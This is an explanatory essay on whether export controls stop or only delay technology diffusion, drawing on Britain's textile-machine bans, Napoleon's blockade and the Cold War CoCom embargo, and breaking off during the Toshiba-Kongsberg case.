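# Can the Spread of Frontier Technology Be Stopped or Only Delayed?

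## The two views, and how to tell a delay from a lag

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others who can use it. Most of it happens through trade, teaching and imitation. Governments usually encourage it, but they try to restrict technologies that affect military power or an industrial lead they want to keep. Britain once banned the export of textile machines, and the Western allies embargoed many goods bound for the Soviet bloc. Governments have also tried to hold back uranium centrifuges, encryption software and the machines that make advanced computer chips. The most recent controls cover the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so withholding it from a foreign army usually means withholding it from foreign factories too.

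The question of whether such policies achieve anything has two standard answers. One is that technology reaches every capable state whatever governments do. The other is that precise intervention at a few hard-to-replace points can slow the spread, and that the time gained is valuable even if the rival eventually acquires the technology. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and Anthropic, which builds AI models, are now having a version of this argument, but it is much older than either company and applies to other technologies too.

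### What each view claims

The inevitability view has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, no policy can stop a technology from reaching the states able to use it, and attempts to do so barely change when it arrives. In the weak form, policy may determine whether a rival gets the technology this decade or the next, but the rival still gets it and the outcome is the same.

The delay view also has an ambitious version, in which the goal is prevention, or keeping an actor from ever getting a technology. The modest version claims only that controls on a few chokepoints can delay acquisition long enough to matter. A chokepoint is a hard-to-replace input that the technology needs and few suppliers can provide. A government that controls one can monitor those few suppliers instead of every workshop and laboratory. Leakage and domestic substitution weaken the control over time. Leakage is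 the flow of the controlled technology past the controls, through smuggling, theft, rental, middlemen or legal gaps. Domestic substitution occurs when the target replaces the denied foreign product with its own.

Weak inevitability and the modest delay view can both be true of the same country and the same machine. The country may get the machine eventually, but three years later than it would have without the control. Someone who answers a proposed control with "they'll get it anyway" has therefore not yet disagreed with the person proposing it. The disagreement is about how long the delay lasts, what anyone does with it and what must be given up to get it.

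Weak inevitability is a modest claim, and may well be right most of the time, if "outcome" means only that the rival ends up with the technology. It is a far bolder claim if "outcome" means the wider course of events, such as who is safer, which treaties exist and who won the war, because it then means that nothing done during the delay changes any of these. Evidence that rivals eventually catch up does not establish this bolder claim.

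### Why technology might spread regardless

The oldest argument for inevitability starts from inventions that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?* with a list of 148 such cases. The list credits both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray with the telephone in 1876, and both Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley with oxygen in 1774. Ogburn argued that inventors build with what already exists. In his view, nobody could have built a streetcar in the last ice age, but once steam, metals and the pulley existed, somebody would combine them, and it mattered little who. The psychologist Dean Simonton later merged this list with others into 1,546 cases. According to Kelly (2010), he found the pattern one would expect if inventors were more or less interchangeable.

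The argument still has defenders. *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that the "tech tree is discovered, not forged". It reasons that each innovation needs earlier ones, so the order of discovery is largely fixed. It also notes that isolated societies facing similar problems have arrived at the same basic technologies. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that total determinism of this kind is false and that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

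Simultaneous invention proves less about controls than it seems to. A list of inventions made twice leaves out those made only once, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of technology that was bound to appear. Some of the entries were also decades apart. Immanuel Kant proposed the nebular hypothesis, on which the solar system formed out of a cloud of gas, in 1755, 41 years before Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it in 1796. Gregor Mendel's results on heredity date from 1865 and were rediscovered 35 years later, in 1900. A government trying to hold back a rival would be very pleased with a delay of that length.

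A larger problem is that the argument is about invention, while the dispute over controls is about diffusion. Bell and Gray worked in the same country with the same wire and batteries. Their case suggests that people who have all the necessary inputs will soon arrive at the invention. A chokepoint control withholds one of those inputs, so it could succeed even if Ogburn and Thomas were right about everything on their list.

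A second reason for expecting diffusion is that copying costs less than inventing. The pioneer pays for the failed designs as well as the good one, without knowing whether a good one exists. The follower knows that it exists, and can often buy a sample or hire someone who has worked on it. The cost of following also tends to fall with time. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) built a theory of who takes up new ways of fighting. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, the theory predicts that the price of a first nuclear bomb falls as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, so poorer states can enter. Horowitz also held that the enormous expense had always been a serious brake on the spread of these weapons, since a price can fall for decades and still be too high for most buyers.

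The third reason is competition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the most careful version of this argument in 2015, in a defence of technological determinism, which had become a term of abuse. He argued that a single firm or ministry plainly has choices about which technologies to use and how, but that across whole societies and long periods these choices seem to stop mattering, because military and economic rivalry rewards those who adopt what works. States that reject an effective weapon or an efficient industry lose ground to states that accept it, and then they either imitate their rivals or decline. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humanity might lose influence to AI by small steps, summarises the result: competition constrains outcomes at the large scale even if everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive choices. The same paper quotes a harsher version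 from MacInnes and colleagues (2024), that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Dafoe's mechanism explains why a state denied a technology will want it badly, and so will pay smugglers and fund substitutes, but not how quickly the state will succeed. A theory can be right about the large-scale pattern even if the dates shift by five or ten years, and the delay view requires only a shift of that size.

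Competition also doesn't always force rivals to copy a technology. The historian Alex Roland argued in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses his position against deterministic accounts of AI. Even for readers who don't accept Roland's full position, the aircraft carrier shows that rivals have other options. It was the dominant weapon at sea after the Second World War, but most naval powers never built a carrier fleet. Rivalry forced them to respond to it, and most chose something cheaper. They allied themselves with the United States, left the contest, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles.

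### Why it often spreads slowly

The carrier is one of the main cases in Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. In this theory, a state or armed group needs the money to buy or build a military innovation and the ability to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but comparatively little reorganisation, and a state can spread the spending over many years and still gain a significant capability. Suicide bombing is cheap but organisationally hard to adopt. Horowitz argues that this is why al-Qaeda adopted it while the Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA, older organisations with established methods, did not.

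The theory implies that wealth alone does not determine how well a state adopts an innovation. Rich states do well with expensive innovations but often struggle with those that upset their doctrine and bureaucracy. A newcomer may have less of either to change. The dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship that made earlier battleships obsolete, helped Germany gain on Britain after a slow start because Germany had no large old fleet to convert or abandon.

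Economists describe a similar obstacle in terms of absorptive capacity, the skills, money and organisation an actor needs to put an acquired technology to use. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), uses the example of the motor car. A country that imports cars still needs roads, filling stations and repair shops, and the paper stresses that even a plainly superior technology can spread slowly when such things are lacking.

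Some of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A blueprint gives the dimensions of a part, but it may not show which step in making it usually goes wrong, or how a machine sounds when it is running properly. A team with stolen drawings may have to learn such things by breaking equipment, as the histories of uranium centrifuges show. Copying is therefore easy mainly for those who already know most of what the original makers know.

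Friction of this kind would exist even without export controls, but it affects how much difference they make. Forbidding a sale changes nothing if the state lacks the engineers or the money to use the technology, so a control can only matter to actors who were otherwise close to adopting it. For those actors, friction can make the control stronger. A ban on a machine hurts more if building a replacement would take years of practice, and a ban on visiting technicians may hurt more than the ban on the machine.

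### How long technologies take in general

Economists have used two centuries of data to measure how long technologies take to spread across countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars, and found an average of 41 years.

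The estimates come from the shape of a curve. In simplified form, the model that Fink and colleagues use is

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the amount of a technology in use (or of the output it produces) in a given country, t is the current year and τ is the year of invention. D is the adoption lag, the number of years between invention and arrival in that country. For any one technology the curves of different countries have much the same shape but sit in different places. A larger D moves the curve to the right, meaning the technology came later. A smaller a moves it down, meaning the country uses less of it even after it has arrived. The researchers fit the curve to the data and read off D.

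Newer technologies arrive sooner after they are invented. In the WIPO estimates, the average lag is 119 years for steam and motor ships, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Across the whole set, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention, so a technology invented a century after another has roughly a third of its lag. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), an earlier study that covered more technologies (about 115), found that countries' levels of use had converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

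Only 57% of the country-and-technology pairs in the WIPO study gave estimates that were both plausible and precise, and a few of the retained estimates put a technology's arrival slightly before its invention. The study also measures lags from invention, whereas the lag that matters in a contest between states starts when the leader first uses the technology. For electric cars, the study counts from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and finds an average lag of 37 years, but the countries in the sample differ from one another by only about a year. The 37 years therefore reflect how long every country waited for a usable electric car, rather than how far some countries were behind others.

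Most importantly, the average lags are not evidence that controls worked. Most of the technologies in the sample, such as tractors, telephones, fertiliser and lorries, were things that sellers were eager to sell. The tractor's average lag was 65 years, though no embargo kept it out of most of the world. Comin and colleagues also found that countries keep nearly the same ranking from one technology to the next, which suggests that the lags come from lasting features of the countries, such as income and schooling, rather than from restrictions on particular goods. Spinning machinery fits this reading too, even though Britain did try to keep it at home. Its average lag of 117 years, counted from 1779, runs to 1896, more than half a century after Britain lifted the ban.

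The short modern lags prove just as little in the other direction. 4G networks spread within two years because equipment makers and phone companies wanted them to, which doesn't show how fast a technology spreads when its only suppliers refuse to sell. The figures can help us guess what would have happened without a control. For a recent technology in a country with good engineers, we should usually guess a lag of years rather than decades.

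### A worked example

Suppose a leading state first uses a new machine in year 0 and forbids its export. A rival gets the machine working in year 11. The lag, the time between the leader's first use and the follower's, is 11 years whatever caused it. Now suppose that without the export ban the rival would have had the machine in year 8, because it needed that long to train engineers and build the factories that supply the parts. The delay is the part of the lag that the policy caused:

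delay = actual date − date without the policy = 11 − 8 = 3 years

The ban delayed the machine by three years, from year 8 to year 11, so a minister who credits it with eleven years of safety overstates its effect by eight years. The machine's arrival in year 11 doesn't show that the ban failed, as a critic might claim, unless the aim was to prevent the machine altogether.

The delay is hard to measure because historians can observe that the rival got the technology in year 11, but they have to infer that it would have got it in year 8 without the ban. They can base this on the rival's own plans, the orders it placed before the ban, or the time that similar countries took without one. An error of two years in either direction is modest for this sort of guesswork, but it can determine whether the policy looks impressive or nearly useless. If the true figure was year 6, the delay was 5 years,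 and if it was year 10, the delay was 1.

The delay can even be negative. Suppose the ban frightened the rival into a crash programme, and that without the ban the rival would have kept importing a few machines and not mastered the technology until year 13. The policy would then have brought the date forward by two years. Whether it did depends on whether "having the technology" means importing the machines or being able to make them.

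### First possession and scale

So far the example treats a technology as something a state either has or lacks. This is nearly right for some weapons. Horowitz stresses that even a crude nuclear weapon gives its owner great power, so the date a state gets its first one matters a great deal, and more than the date it gets its fiftieth. Quantity matters much more for ships, machine tools or computers. The aim of a control may then be a gap in scale, where both sides have the technology but one has more of it.

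The gap between when rich and poor countries get a technology can shrink while the gap in how much they use it grows. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) followed 25 technologies in 132 countries and found this pattern over two centuries. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after they reached Britain, while computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after they reached the United States. Yet relative to the size of each economy, the long-run gap in use was wider for the computers (1.6 on a logarithmic scale) than for the ships (0.9). In the paper's simulations, the changes in arrival and use together account for about 80% of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

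Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as rich countries on average. For mobile networks, they find that the gap has closed or reversed, with developing economies at 135% of the rich countries' level for 4G. But the mobile data count the people a network covers, not how much they use it, so this result is weak evidence of the scale of use.

Like the lags, none of these gaps required an export control. But they do show that "everyone gets it in the end" can be true of first possession and badly misleading about power. In the worked example, the rival that runs its first machine in year 11 may face a leader with ten thousand of them. A control that continues past that date could still have an effect, but showing this would require comparing how many machines the rival has with how many it would have had without the control.

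### Five questions for each case

People who claim that a control worked or failed often compare a lag in one case with a gap in scale in another. Asking the same questions about every case helps prevent this.

1. What did the policy withhold? It may have been a finished product, a machine for making it, a material, a design or the people who knew how to use them, and the answer decides whether there was a chokepoint at all.
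2. How did it leak? The route matters as well as the amount. A smuggled machine without spare parts is worth less than an engineer who emigrates.
3. How long was the delay? The answer has to come with a date for what would have happened otherwise, and with some account of how anyone could know.
4. What did anyone use the delay for? Time helps the side that gained it only if something happens in the interval, such as building a defence, reaching an agreement or pulling further ahead.
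5. What did it cost? The bill includes lost sales and enforcement, quarrels with allies whose firms also lose sales, and any push the policy gave to the rival's own industry.

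## Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers, 1718–1843

For more than a century Britain tried by law to keep its industrial techniques at home. Parliament banned recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers in 1718 and kept some controls on exporting machinery until 1843. During that time British inventors mechanised cotton spinning, so a policy that began with clockmakers and woollen workers came to cover the most valuable technology of the age. France and the United States both worked hard to get that technology.

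### What the laws forbade

Parliament passed the 1718 act on skilled workers after John Law, a Scottish financier in French service, had recruited 200 to 300 British workers and family members for France. Anyone who enticed a worker in wool, metal or clockmaking to go abroad risked a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Workers already abroad had six months to come home after a warning from a British ambassador or consul. Those who stayed away forfeited all their property in Britain, could no longer inherit there and lost the Crown's protection.

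An act of 1749 raised the penalty for recruiting skilled workers to go abroad. It became £500 and a year in prison for each worker, and £1,000 and two years for a repeat offence. The act also set a £200 fine for exporting the tools of the wool and silk trades. Three acts between 1774 and 1782 extended the controls to cotton and linen, and acts of 1785 and 1786 added the iron and steel trades and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. By then the ban covered models and plans as well as machines. David Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973) counts ten major laws of this kind between 1695 and 1799.

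Customs officers did most of the enforcement, and Parliament used rewards and penalties to motivate them. An officer who seized tools on a ship bound for a foreign port kept half the auction proceeds. One who knowingly let them through was fined £100 and lost his post. Captains who carried them also faced a £100 fine, and any private person who successfully sued an offender received half the penalty. The Board of Trade, the government's committee on commerce, coordinated the work, and consuls abroad sent it reports. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) reprints a government notice from April 1814 that sets out these rewards and penalties. The government published the notice because artisans were still leaving, 96 years after the first act.

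Officers found skilled workers harder to detect than machines, because a skilled man could call himself a labourer and leave among the many other emigrants. About 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812. When Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, American customs men asked how he had left without swearing a false oath. They laughed when he answered with a joke from the poet Samuel Butler about who is responsible for an oath. Recruiters ran a greater risk than emigrants. Lieven Bauwens, a businessman from Ghent, and his British associates faced trial in 1798–99 for luring workers to France by telling them they were going to Hamburg.

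### How the technology leaked

Much of the leakage consisted of people, and the French state paid for a good deal of it. The economist Réka Juhász describes the effort in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2014), drawing on earlier historians. In the 1780s the French government commissioned industrial spies, paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and gave British builders a subsidy for each set of machines they sold. Private spinners also recruited, including François Bernard Boyer-Fonfrède in Toulouse, who hired 12 engineers from Britain to build a six-storey water-powered mill. When they had finished, a firm in Aix hired three of them and a firm in the Gironde hired another. During the Revolutionary Wars the government offered work to British prisoners of war with textile skills, and many accepted. Clark (2002), in *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution,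 1860-2000*, reports an estimate that up to 1,400 British artisans were living in France by 1824.

A single emigrant could equip many mills if he built machines for others. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, settled in Verviers, in present-day Belgium, in about 1798. In 1807 he opened a workshop in Liège that made machines for carding and spinning wool, and his firm grew quickly by selling to mills across the French Empire.

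Samuel Slater had served a seven-year apprenticeship in an English mill, according to lecture notes from Clemson University. Jeremy recounts that Slater left Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward to a machine builder. In 1790 he started spinning in an old building in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, with money from the merchant Moses Brown and his partners. Three years later they opened a new mill with water frames, the water-powered spinning machines that Richard Arkwright had introduced in England. Local blacksmiths made the metal parts to Slater's instructions, which drew on knowledge that customs officers searching for models or plans could not have seized.

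Smugglers also sent machines abroad, in pieces or under false descriptions. An informer told the Board of Trade in 1822 that smugglers were sending packages to Rye, on the south coast, for fishermen to carry across the Channel. Owners could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research.

A machine was often useless without someone who knew how to assemble and run it. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, then the most advanced spinning machine, from England to Philadelphia, and nobody there managed to assemble it. According to Clemson's notes, the first useful drawings of textile equipment date to 1812 and the first published description of how to run it to 1832. Until then the know-how was largely tacit, so the ban on emigration probably did more to keep the technology in Britain than the ban on exporting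 machines, even though it was harder to enforce.

### The arguments over repeal

The main supporters of the ban were textile manufacturers, who feared that foreigners with British machines would take their markets. But in 1786 Joseph Smith and Robert Peel, both in the cotton trade, said they didn't fear foreign competition because, although foreigners might get the machines at any time, the British would still have the advantage of experience in using them.

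In 1824 a parliamentary committee took up the question at the urging of the radical politician Joseph Hume. Hume thought the emigration law unjust because a rich man could spend his whole fortune in France, while a poor man whose only wealth was his skill could not take it there. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, added that many emigrants would have come home when trade turned bad abroad if the law had not made them think of themselves as outlaws.

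By Jeremy's account, the committee and its successor in 1825 also heard witnesses disagree about what it takes to copy a machine. London engineers, led by the toolmaker Henry Maudslay, thought the French needed only the drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that even a model was not enough and that copying required a full-sized machine. The millwright William Fairbairn said that the French already had English machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suspects that both sides were generalising from their own trades. The London engineers had built hardly any textile machinery, and Maudslay probably overestimated foreign workshops that did not yet have his precision metal-cutting tools.

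If the manufacturers were right about copying, the machine was a chokepoint. Parliament acted more or less on that view when it let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery. Manchester machine makers found this coherent because building a machine now took several specialised trades, and no single emigrant could take them all with him. Hume thought it would be wiser to export the machines and keep the workmen.

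From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of machinery. By 1843 it had received 2,098 applications and refused only about one in ten. It readily approved machines for India, Egypt and New Zealand, but was stricter about Europe and the United States. By the early 1840s exporters could ship machine tools more or less freely, so foreign workshops could legally buy the tools to build machines that were still banned from export. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from the Board's records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

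Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, attacked the ban in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing. He said it sacrificed machine makers "for the imagined benefit" of machine users. He considered the makers much more intelligent, and thought they might eventually outnumber the users if export were free. He also thought that supporters of the ban were too confident of keeping new devices secret and underestimated how far machines might still improve. Even if nothing leaked, the ban could hold back improvement by shrinking the market for the people who would invent the next machine.

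By the early 1840s some textile manufacturers had come to support free trade, and workshops on the Continent and in America were making more of their own machines. Parliament ended the machinery ban in August 1843, and Lancashire machine builders soon had a large foreign business. Platts, one of the biggest, exported at least half its output in 1845–70, according to Clark. Foreign demand was growing anyway, so that figure overstates what the ban had cost machine makers in earlier years, but it suggests Babbage was right that they bore the cost.

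### How long the machines took to arrive

Clark compiled the dates when each machine first came into use in different countries, partly from Jeremy's later work. Some machines may have arrived earlier than the records show.

| Machine | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1768 | 1772 (4 years) | 1775 (7 years) |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 (10 years) | 1789 (20 years) |
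| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1800 (21 years) | 1789 (10 years) |
| Power loom | 1800 | no date | 1811 (11 years) |
| Watt steam engine | 1775 | 1778 (3 years) | 1803 (28 years) |

The jenny reached France within four years, before the 1774 act had restricted the export of cotton machinery. The water frame and the mule came later and took much longer. The ban may have slowed them, but they would have taken longer than the jenny without any law, because they were larger and more complicated. The jenny was a small, cheap machine that a spinner turned by hand.

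The Watt engine is a useful check on the ban's effect because the Board of Trade often exempted steam engines, and its makers exported regularly even during the wars with France. The engine reached France in three years but took 28 to reach the United States, the longest lag in the table. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom, 2025) explains that Americans were short of capital and had cheap firewood. An expensive engine that saved fuel therefore had limited appeal there, even when the Board allowed its export.

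The date of first use is also a poor guide to how widely a technology was used. France had the spinning machines, but on a scale that hardly mattered. According to Juhász, France had about 900 jennies in 1790 and Britain about 18,000. About 150 British firms used the water frame, compared with four in France, and the French mills were much smaller.

Clark writes that the ban's effect "is not known". Rosenbloom calls the laws "largely ineffective" and argues that getting the designs was often easier than using them profitably in a country with different wages and resources. In 1787 British customs stopped an attempt by the American official Tench Coxe to have plans of Arkwright's water frame smuggled out, but he got models by another route within a year. This is one of the few cases where we can date a delay caused by enforcement.

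The lag also has other explanations. In *The Industrial Revolution in miniature*, the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that the jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France, where wages were lower relative to the price of equipment. If so, many French spinners would have turned it down even without the ban. Jeremy's later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, concluded that secretiveness was the greatest barrier to the technology's spread. Mill owners had their own reasons for shutting strangers out, and would have done so without any law.

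Still, the ban probably had some effect. Juhász argues that the French could get blueprints and some British experts, but not the wide access to practical experience that free trade in machines and workers would have brought. After 1843, British machine builders sold foreigners the machines together with plans for the mill and the managers and skilled workers to start it up. A French spinner who could have bought all this in 1785 would surely have learned faster. The ban could plausibly have delayed the water frame and the mule by a few years, but not by the full 10 or 21.

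### What Napoleon's blockade did for French spinning

French spinners blamed their slow progress on cheap British yarn and petitioned Napoleon to keep British cotton goods out. At the start of the Napoleonic Wars in 1803, French machine-spun yarn cost twice as much as British yarn, and French mills could not spin the finest grades. Britain refused to sell its spinning machines but was eager to sell the goods they made, so French mills still learning the trade had to compete from the start with firms that had decades of practice.

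Juhász used the wars to test this. Britain controlled the sea, so Napoleon could not blockade its ports. From 1806 he tried instead to close the ports of Europe to British goods. The closure was fairly effective in the north, where British exports fell to a fifth of their peak. It failed in the south, especially after Spain rose against French rule in 1808, and exports to southern Europe tripled. British goods bound for northern France had to take long, expensive routes, while the routes to southern France changed much less. Some French regions therefore got far more protection from British competition than others, for reasons unrelated to how suitable they were for cotton spinning.

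Juhász measured the change in trade routes from shipping reports in *Lloyd's List*, a London newspaper, using a program to pick out voyages between Britain and the Continent over twenty years. For the spinning industry she assembled handwritten archival records of capacity in each French department. In simplified form, her comparison is

S = a + d + g·C + e

where S is a department's mechanised spinning capacity in a given year and C is the cost of trading with Britain. The term a stands for everything fixed about the department, such as its rivers, d for anything that affected all departments in that year, and e for what remains unexplained. The number of interest is g, which measures how much more capacity a department gained when its trading costs rose further than those of other departments.

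The effect was large. The predicted difference in spinning-capacity growth between a department at the 25th percentile of increases in trading costs and one at the 75th was about as large as the average department's entire capacity at the end of the blockade. Juhász found no such effect in wool spinning or leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt. That makes it less likely that northern France was simply doing better in general. Raw cotton did not come from Britain, and its supply suffered about equally across the Empire, so differences in supply are unlikely to explain the result. She also found no sign that conscription had pushed employers towards machines by making workers scarce.

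Departments with more spinning capacity at the end of the wars still had larger industries and more productive firms around 1840. Juhász estimates 1.3 standard deviations of extra productivity in 1840 for each standard deviation of extra capacity per person in 1812. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the peace, so this alone doesn't show that French mills could have survived open competition. But French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after the wars, which suggests that some mills could have.

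An export control that cuts a rival off from finished goods can build up the rival's industry, because it gives local producers customers they could not have won otherwise. Similarly, Rosenbloom counts the US Embargo Act of 1807, which closed off most of the country's own foreign trade, among the accidents that helped American industry get started. Juhász points out that France already had most of what mechanised spinning required, including plenty of weavers to buy the yarn, and she expects such protection to help much less where those conditions are missing.

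Juhász's results also count against the view that technology inevitably spreads. France knew about the machines, had working examples and spent public money on spreading them, yet used few of them until British yarn became harder to get. As late as 1850, France and Belgium, which the blockade had protected from British competition, had larger spinning industries than Continental countries it had not protected. Juhász concludes that adoption was "far from inevitable". But the obstacle in this case was competition from Britain, so her finding doesn't support the idea that Britain's export ban held France back.

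The blockade is an imperfect parallel to an export ban. Napoleon imposed it to ruin British trade, and Britain did all it could to keep selling. It kept British yarn out of French markets while French spinners went on using British machines and know-how that had already leaked. A government that bans its own exports can choose what to withhold. If it withholds only the product, it shields the rival's producers from competition, roughly as Napoleon shielded the spinners of northern France. If it also withholds the machines that make the product, the rival will find it harder to produce a substitute, but its own machine builders then gain a protected market, as Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have.

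## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

Britain had tried to keep its textile machines at home by policing its own ports. That approach would not have worked for the United States in the Cold War, because the Soviet Union could buy many of the same goods in Western Europe and later in Japan. An embargo would work only if the other exporters joined. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and these exporters negotiated its terms in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris.

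### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, its NATO allies apart from Iceland, and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against trade with the Soviet bloc.

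CoCom kept separate lists for arms, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods. The industrial list covered computers, software, telecommunications, metalworking machines and power-generating equipment, and it caused most of the arguments. Decisions had to be unanimous, so a single government could block a new entry or another member's request for an exception. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws, which in some countries covered products but not technical data.

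A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of these requests a year. The Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

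### From products to know-how

In 1976 the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* argued that the West was controlling the wrong things. The report, by a panel of Pentagon advisers, is usually called the Bucy Report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The American export office was then receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, and the panel complained that officials examined a routine product sale as closely as a contract to teach the Soviets how to make the product.

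The panel ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. The most effective included turnkey factories, which the supplier builds, equips and hands over ready to run, and licences that came with extensive teaching. Trade exhibits and sales of products without maintenance data came near the bottom. The panel thought engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. It did want tight control of one kind of chokepoint, "keystone" equipment, meaning the one specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary ones.

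The panel, which advised the Pentagon, held something close to the modest delay view and did not expect controls to work forever. It called a technological lead "extremely perishable", because a follower gains both from its own work and from the general spread of knowledge. If both countries were improving the same technology by small steps, the gap would close whatever the controls did, and governments could at most preserve a useful lead for a while. If the leader had made a sudden leap, it could protect its lead for longer, because few people yet knew how the new method worked.

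The panel wanted to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list and use the time saved to watch transfers of know-how, but the controls grew. The Pentagon drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including computer networks, software, sensors and advanced optics, and the United States pressed its allies to adopt similar controls. Officials could often tell a military product from a civilian one, but they found it much harder to make that distinction for know-how, because the skills needed to make chips for a calculator are also useful for making missile chips.

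The Bucy Report contributed to this problem because its reasoning implied that hardly any computer was harmless. It argued that even commercial computers improved the Soviets' "cultural" preparedness to use advanced technology, since running them trained programmers and managers whom the state could later move to military work.

The product controls also widened for political reasons. Western firms had helped equip the Kama River truck plant, which officials had considered non-strategic, and in 1979 its trucks carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan. After the invasion, the United States urged its allies to restrict personal computers. The Pentagon still insisted on those controls in 1984, when The Economist wrote that the machines "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported a Reagan administration plan to expand the critical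 technologies list and to limit what the Soviets could learn from American universities.

### What the Soviets obtained anyway

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) described the Soviet collection effort in detail. Soviet weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. From 1976 to 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. By the early 1980s Western documents and equipment were helping about 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing a radar for their own aircraft.

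About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified. Stricter rules on exporting machines would have done little to stop them from collecting these documents. A separate Soviet programme bought production equipment in bulk, often through middlemen, and obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. According to another CIA document from the period, the Soviets equipped Zelenograd, their equivalent of Silicon Valley, from scratch with Western technology.

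These findings undermined part of the Bucy Report. Soviet engineers were copying Western chips so closely that they reused an American part number on one copy. The Pentagon therefore concluded that protecting dual-use products mattered as much as protecting know-how.

Still, the collectors met only about a third of the requests they received each year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a strong sign that export controls, industrial security and counterintelligence "do have an effect". That is plausible, but requests could also go unmet because budgets were limited or the requests were unrealistic. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of CoCom from that of Western counterintelligence.

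### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The best-known leak concerned machines for making submarine propellers. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB, approached a small Japanese trading company. That company took the request to Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba.

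The first order, dated April 1981, was for four milling machines costing $17.4 million in total. Each stood two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. They could control movement along nine axes at once, which let them cut the curved blades very smoothly. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing the propellers.

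CoCom banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that the first four machines it was exporting were a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler machines. Under an April 1983 order, Toshiba Machine shipped four more machines, each with five axes, disguised as drilling machines. All eight went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

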